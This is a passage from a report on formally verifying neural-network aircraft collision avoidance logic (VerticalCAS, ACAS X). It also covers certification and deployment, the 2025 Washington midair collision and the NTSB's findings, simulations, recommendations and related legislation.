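Jeannin and colleagues had proved safety for a system that may choose any advisory whose safe region contains the intruder. A network that only ever makes choices open to that system is covered by the same proof. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a general method:

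1. Start with a proved hybrid program and its invariant, the condition that stays true throughout the flight.
2. Use a tool called ModelPlex to derive a formula from the program, the *monitor*, which states the allowed choices in each state.
3. Have a verifier search for a state in which the invariant is true but the network's choice violates the monitor.
4. If there is no such state, put the network into the hybrid program in place of the free choice. The safety theorem still holds.

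In the notation of hybrid programs, the three statements involved are:

```
Proved before:      start → [ (any allowed choice; motion)∗ ] no NMAC
Verifier checks:    invariant → monitor, for every input to the network
It follows that:    start → [ (network's choice; motion)∗ ] no NMAC
```

The result holds for any length of time because the earlier proof shows that every allowed choice keeps the invariant true, so the verifier doesn't have to calculate any flight paths.

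The third step is difficult because the invariant and the monitor contain the parabolas of the safe regions, while the usual network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Approximating the parabolas with straight lines can produce false counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second program, Mosaic, which approximates the curves, runs the verifier nnenum and then checks each reported counterexample against the exact formula. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear wherever none of its units switches on or off, so the exact formula there involves only the network's few inputs instead of its 270 units.

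Mosaic also reduces the number of searches. The conditions for one of the VerticalCAS networks could combine in up to 39 trillion ways, but Mosaic grouped them into about 19,000 queries to the verifier.

Teuber and colleagues tested eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict". The intruder flew level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship, with 6 to 40 seconds left until the loss of horizontal separation.

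| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Proved | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthened descent, 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthened climb, 1,500 ft/min | Violated | 11,323 | 4.89 |
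| Strengthened descent, 2,500 ft/min | Violated | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthened climb, 2,500 ft/min | Violated | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one counterexample, the ownship is following an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The network reverses it to a descent, which leads to an NMAC 6 seconds later. The invariant requires the previous advisory to be safe in the current state, so keeping the climb would have prevented the NMAC.

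The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check, because the straight-line approximation alone produced false counterexamples. For the networks that failed, the program lists every region that contains a counterexample. The regions vary in size, so their number doesn't indicate how often the network fails. The condition requires each advisory to be safe forever, so some failures may be harmless in practice, like many counterexamples in the ACAS Xa table.

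The two successful proofs do not show that VerticalCAS as a whole is safe. If the "do not climb" network advises a descent, one second later the network for descents takes over, and that network failed verification. The analysis also leaves out every "clear of conflict" output, the source of two-thirds of the counterexamples found by Julian and colleagues. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they also found counterexamples for the two networks that had passed.

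The researchers did complete the whole process for a simpler system, a network that controls a car's distance from the car in front. The first version was unsafe in about 3 percent of its input range. They retrained it twice, with extra training in the unsafe regions, and then proved it safe for trips of any length, except at very small distances, which they left to an emergency brake.

### Why the verdicts differ

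The four methods tested different networks under different assumptions:

| | Julian and colleagues | Julian and Kochenderfer | Bak and Tran | Teuber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | VerticalCAS, 270 units each | VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, 125 units each | ACAS Xu prototype, 300 units each | VerticalCAS, 270 units each |
| Pilot's response | Immediate | Within set limits; 3-second delay tested for VerticalCAS | Immediate and exact | Immediate, at the minimum acceleration or more |
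| Sensor error | None | 5 percent of distance tested for HorizontalCAS, no proof | None | None |
| Time covered | Unlimited if every advisory passes | Unlimited | From first contact, checked once per second | Unlimited if every network passes |
| Verdict | 3,957 counterexamples | No NMAC within narrow limits | NMACs at many speeds; none for a fast ownship after rounding | Two networks pass, six fail |

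VerticalCAS appears in three of the columns, once with a proof of safety and twice with thousands of counterexamples. These results are compatible, partly because Julian and Kochenderfer trained smaller networks than those in the other two studies. They also assumed a pilot who normally responds about 50 percent harder than the g/4 minimum in those studies.

The result also depends on the states from which the analysis starts. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from the beginning, so a bad advisory counted only if the aircraft could reach the state in which the network gives it. Teuber and colleagues tested every state in which the previous advisory was still safe, even if the network's own earlier advisories would have kept the aircraft away from it. Their test can therefore reject a network that would never cause an NMAC in a complete encounter. But it also covers encounters that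 begin late, for example when the sensors first detect an intruder 10 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

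## Certification, service and the 2025 Washington collision

Before an airliner can carry ACAS X, the aviation industry has to agree on a standard for it, and a regulator has to approve both the equipment and its installation. Katz and colleagues describe four steps:

1. RTCA, an American standards organization, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish a joint standard. The people who write it come from regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators and the unions of pilots and controllers.
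2. The FAA issues a *technical standard order*, which tells manufacturers how to build equipment that meets the standard. The European regulator issues its own version.
3. A manufacturer shows that its equipment meets the requirements for a particular type of aircraft and receives a certificate for that type.
4. Regulators publish procedures and training guidance for pilots and controllers, and the International Civil Aviation Organization harmonizes them between countries.

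### What regulators accept as evidence

The standards committees consider much of the safety evidence at the first step. The design team regularly gives them results from simulated encounters that show how well the current version prevents NMACs and how often it alerts. Other organizations often evaluate the system independently, and the committees discuss their results too before agreeing on a standard.

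MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2022) prepared a simulation study of this kind for a related technology, detect-and-avoid equipment, to support the FAA's safety assessment and technical standard order. After a committee meeting in January 2022, the laboratory added simulations of equipment with only one sensor.

The ACAS X standard contains the logic, written in the programming language Julia, and a manufacturer's program has to produce the same output. A conformance test can therefore reveal a programming error but not a bad entry in the score table, because a unit that reproduces the bad entry passes.

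The software must also meet a *design assurance level*, which determines how thoroughly the manufacturer must check and document it. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that systems with resolution advisories need a higher level than systems that only show traffic, because pilots have to follow the advisories. Systems with advisories also cost at least ten times as much.

Formal proofs have no stated role in these four steps. Katz and colleagues discuss them as a way to validate a collision avoidance system but do not list them among the requirements for approval. Formal proofs did influence the design, since the developers made the tracking software more stable after Kouskoulas and colleagues tested their safety controller. Manufacturers may also use proofs for software assurance under DO-333, a separate standard from 2011. Such a proof can show that a program carries out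 the published logic, but not that the logic prevents collisions.

Accepting a table of optimized costs in place of written rules was already a significant step for regulators. Katz and colleagues expect systems with neural networks to need new approval processes.

### How far ACAS X is in service

RTCA published the first standard for ACAS Xa, DO-385, in 2018 and later revised it as DO-385A. The standard for Xu followed in 2020 and the one for sXu in 2022. The FAA's approvals came later:

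| Version | FAA technical standard order | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xa and Xo | 2020 | No certified commercial product as of about March |
| Xu | 2 March 2026 | Companies are developing equipment |
| Xr | None yet | Committee still writing the standard as of about March |

In 2022 the FAA stopped accepting applications to certify new TCAS equipment, to phase in ACAS X. But The Air Current reported in 2026 that the agency had still not certified a commercial version of Xa, six years after approving the technical standard order. The FAA may have certified one since then. The earlier nine-month operational evaluation of Xa was a test rather than commercial service.

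TCAS suits helicopters poorly. Most fly at heights where TCAS gives no resolution advisories, and few can climb as fast as those advisories require. TCAS also has blind spots directly above and below the aircraft. ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, can advise a turn, a climb or descent, or a combination of the two. One of its modes treats the ground as another intruder so that it can give advisories at low altitude.

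### The collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided about half a mile from Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route too close to the runway's approach path, and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

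The jet carried TCAS, which worked as designed. Jennifer Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board's analysis as she presented it to Congress, gives the sequence. TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" 19.2 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.05 nautical miles apart and the jet was about 450 feet above the ground. It gave no resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses these below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. (In a climb, the limit is 1,100 feet.)

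The crew's training did not allow them to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone. They could only look for the helicopter, and both pilots were busy with the landing. For the first nine seconds, they probably could not distinguish the helicopter's lights from the city lights behind it. The pilots pulled back on the controls about one second before impact.

The Black Hawk had no collision avoidance system and no built-in traffic display. Its pilots had tablets, probably strapped to their thighs, that could show nearby aircraft. The investigators considered it unlikely that the pilots were looking at the tablets while flying low at night with night vision goggles. The tablets' sound did not reach the pilots' helmets.

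TCAS does not issue advisories below certain altitudes, which kept it silent where it might have helped. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, describes these limits as a compromise to reduce unnecessary alerts. When engineers designed TCAS, transponders could not distinguish airborne aircraft from those on the ground, so a landing crew might have received an advisory to avoid a parked airplane. Early trials in airline service led the designers to raise the limit. ACAS Xa has better data but keeps the same limits so that crews can move between aircraft with the old and new systems.

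According to AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision*, Homendy urged Congress in December 2025 to remove a section of a defense bill on military helicopter flights near Washington, partly because the section relied on alerts that TCAS suppresses at low altitude.

### The safety board's simulations

The investigators recreated the encounter and simulated it with other equipment in the two aircraft. The next table combines the simulated alerts with what actually happened. The first entry comes from The Air Current and the others from Homendy.

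| Seconds before the collision | Event | Actual or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | Traffic alert in a helicopter with ACAS X | Simulated |
| 59 | First spoken alert in the jet, from a system that receives position broadcasts | Simulated |
| 48 | Alert on the helicopter pilots' tablets | Simulated |
| 35 | Second spoken alert in the jet from the same system | Simulated |
| About 27 | ACAS Xa traffic advisory in the jet | Simulated |
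| 19 | TCAS traffic advisory in the jet | Actual |
| 1 | The jet's pilots pull back on the controls | Actual |

The alerts at 59 and 35 seconds would also have told the crew where to look. The first would have been "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending." Both alerts depend on *Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast* (ADS-B), in which aircraft regularly transmit their satellite-derived positions (ADS-B Out) and can receive those of other aircraft (ADS-B In). The jet had only ADS-B Out, and the helicopter was not transmitting its position by ADS-B. ADS-B In equipment can also receive traffic data from ground stations, which may be how the jet could have received the helicopter's position in the simulation.

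ACAS Xa gave its traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier than TCAS, even without ADS-B data from the helicopter. But it would not have given a resolution advisory either. The investigators therefore also tested changes that would have allowed one of the aircraft to receive an earlier or stronger warning:

| Simulated change | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xa in the jet, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
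| A development version of ACAS Xr in the helicopter, with the jet's TCAS limits unchanged | More than 50% |

A rough calculation shows why the 300-foot limit would have made such a difference. The jet descended from about 450 feet to the collision altitude of about 278 feet in 19.2 seconds, or roughly 9 feet per second, so it was above 300 feet until two or three seconds before the collision. If it had received an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute with 15 seconds left, and the pilots had responded in the standard way, after 5 seconds and with an acceleration of g/4, the jet would have been about 270 feet higher at the time of the collision than it actually was. That is well over the 100 feet needed to avoid an NMAC, assuming the helicopter stayed on its path.

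### What a simulation of one accident can show

The alert times are the most reliable results because they depend on how the aircraft moved, which the investigators knew in detail, and on when each system's logic would have alerted.

The percentages are harder to interpret. A single replay either ends in an NMAC or does not, so a 90 percent reduction requires many varied runs. Wagner's slides don't give the number of runs or how they varied. The result also depends on how the simulated pilots respond. According to The Air Current, the FAA found that pilots follow 65 percent of climb advisories, and a smaller share close to the ground. If the simulated pilots always complied, a 65 percent compliance rate would lower the reduction from 90 percent to just under 60, assuming that pilots who don't comply face the same risk as without an advisory.

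These figures also cannot be compared with the 17 to 20 percent by which ACAS Xa reduced NMACs in the two largest sets of simulated encounters. Those simulations covered many kinds of encounter and compared Xa with a TCAS that could give resolution advisories. The investigators studied an encounter in which TCAS could not give one, so any useful advisory would be a large improvement.

A simulation of one accident cannot show whether lowering the limits would make flying safer overall, because it leaves out the landings in which an advisory would be unnecessary or harmful. Near this airport, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. Most of these encounters might not trigger an advisory even with lower limits. But a crew that receives an advisory near the runway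 may have to abandon the landing, and a slow aircraft close to the ground may be unable to climb as instructed.

To weigh these risks, engineers need to simulate realistic low-altitude encounters around airports. The main encounter model from 2008 starts at 1,000 feet above the ground, and some models for lower altitudes treat the two aircraft as independent, which is unrealistic when a controller is directing both.

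### Why the proofs did not cover this failure

The jet had TCAS, so the proofs about ACAS X did not apply to it. They would not have revealed the problem even if the jet had carried ACAS Xa.

The model by Jeannin and colleagues treats "clear of conflict" as safe if an advisory one second later would still prevent an NMAC. This reasoning fails for an aircraft descending below 900 feet, because it receives no advisory one second later either. Neither the model nor the score table includes height above the ground. Even if a computer confirmed that every entry in the table is safe, the system would still give no advisory at that height, because the altitude limit overrides the table. The proofs about vertical advisories also assume that the ownship flies straight, but the jet was turning toward the runway.

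The proofs also assume that the system has the exact positions of both aircraft. In the Black Hawk, a broken solder connection had made the transponder send the wrong aircraft address. This did not contribute to the collision, but Homendy notes that two nearby aircraft sending the same address could be dangerous. TCAS and ACAS X use these addresses to determine which aircraft selects its advisory first.

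The neural network checks were less relevant to the accident because they covered an early ACAS Xu prototype and research imitations, none of which was on either aircraft. The networks also do not take height above the ground as an input, so the checks could not have tested the effect of the altitude limit.

### Recommendations and legislation

The NTSB issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. These concern ACAS X directly:

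| Number | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| A-26-32 | Require ACAS X on new aircraft that now have to carry TCAS |
| A-26-33 | Require it on existing aircraft of this kind as well |
| A-26-34 | Evaluate whether ACAS Xa could alert at lower altitudes |
| A-26-35 | If this is safe, require the change on all aircraft that have to carry TCAS |
| A-26-36 | Require ACAS Xr on all helicopters and other rotorcraft in the airspace around the busiest airports, once its standard is published |
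| A-26-57 | Finish and publish the Xr standard (addressed to RTCA) |

Despite the 90 percent figure, the board did not ask the FAA to lower the limits immediately. After the accident, RTCA had already set up a team to study the question. NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* describes a study of pilots' opinions on changes to how ACAS Xa alerts at low altitude and near airports.

Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* that by September 2026 the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable. One was the response to a recommendation to require ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already use ADS-B Out. The FAA had not said whether it would propose such a rule. Ryan does not report how the FAA responded to the recommendations on ACAS X.

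Congress considered two competing bills. The Senate's ROTOR Act would have required ADS-B In on nearly all civil and military aircraft that must use ADS-B Out, and would have required the FAA to prepare a plan for introducing ACAS X. It fell one vote short in the House on 24 February 2026. The House's ALERT Act went further on ACAS X, calling for a study of lower altitude limits and for committees to develop requirements for Xa and Xr. The NTSB objected that the ALERT Act did not fully carry out the recommendations and was so prescriptive that it could hinder the introduction of Xa. The bill also required many aircraft only to be capable of receiving ADS-B signals, which the board considered very different from requiring working equipment.

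The House passed the ALERT Act, and on 17 November leaders of both chambers' transportation committees agreed on the rules for civil aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that the leaders were still negotiating the rules for military aircraft. On 7 December, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement, which both chambers still had to pass.

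*Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agreed bill would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031, including on military aircraft. Larger aircraft would need built-in equipment with visual and audible alerts, while some others could use portable devices. Daleo's summary of the main provisions does not mention a requirement to install ACAS X. The bill would still remove one obstacle to installing it, because ACAS X needs ADS-B In. ADS-B In alone helps pilots notice other aircraft but does not tell them how to avoid a collision. Of the NTSB's 50 recommendations, 47 were still open.
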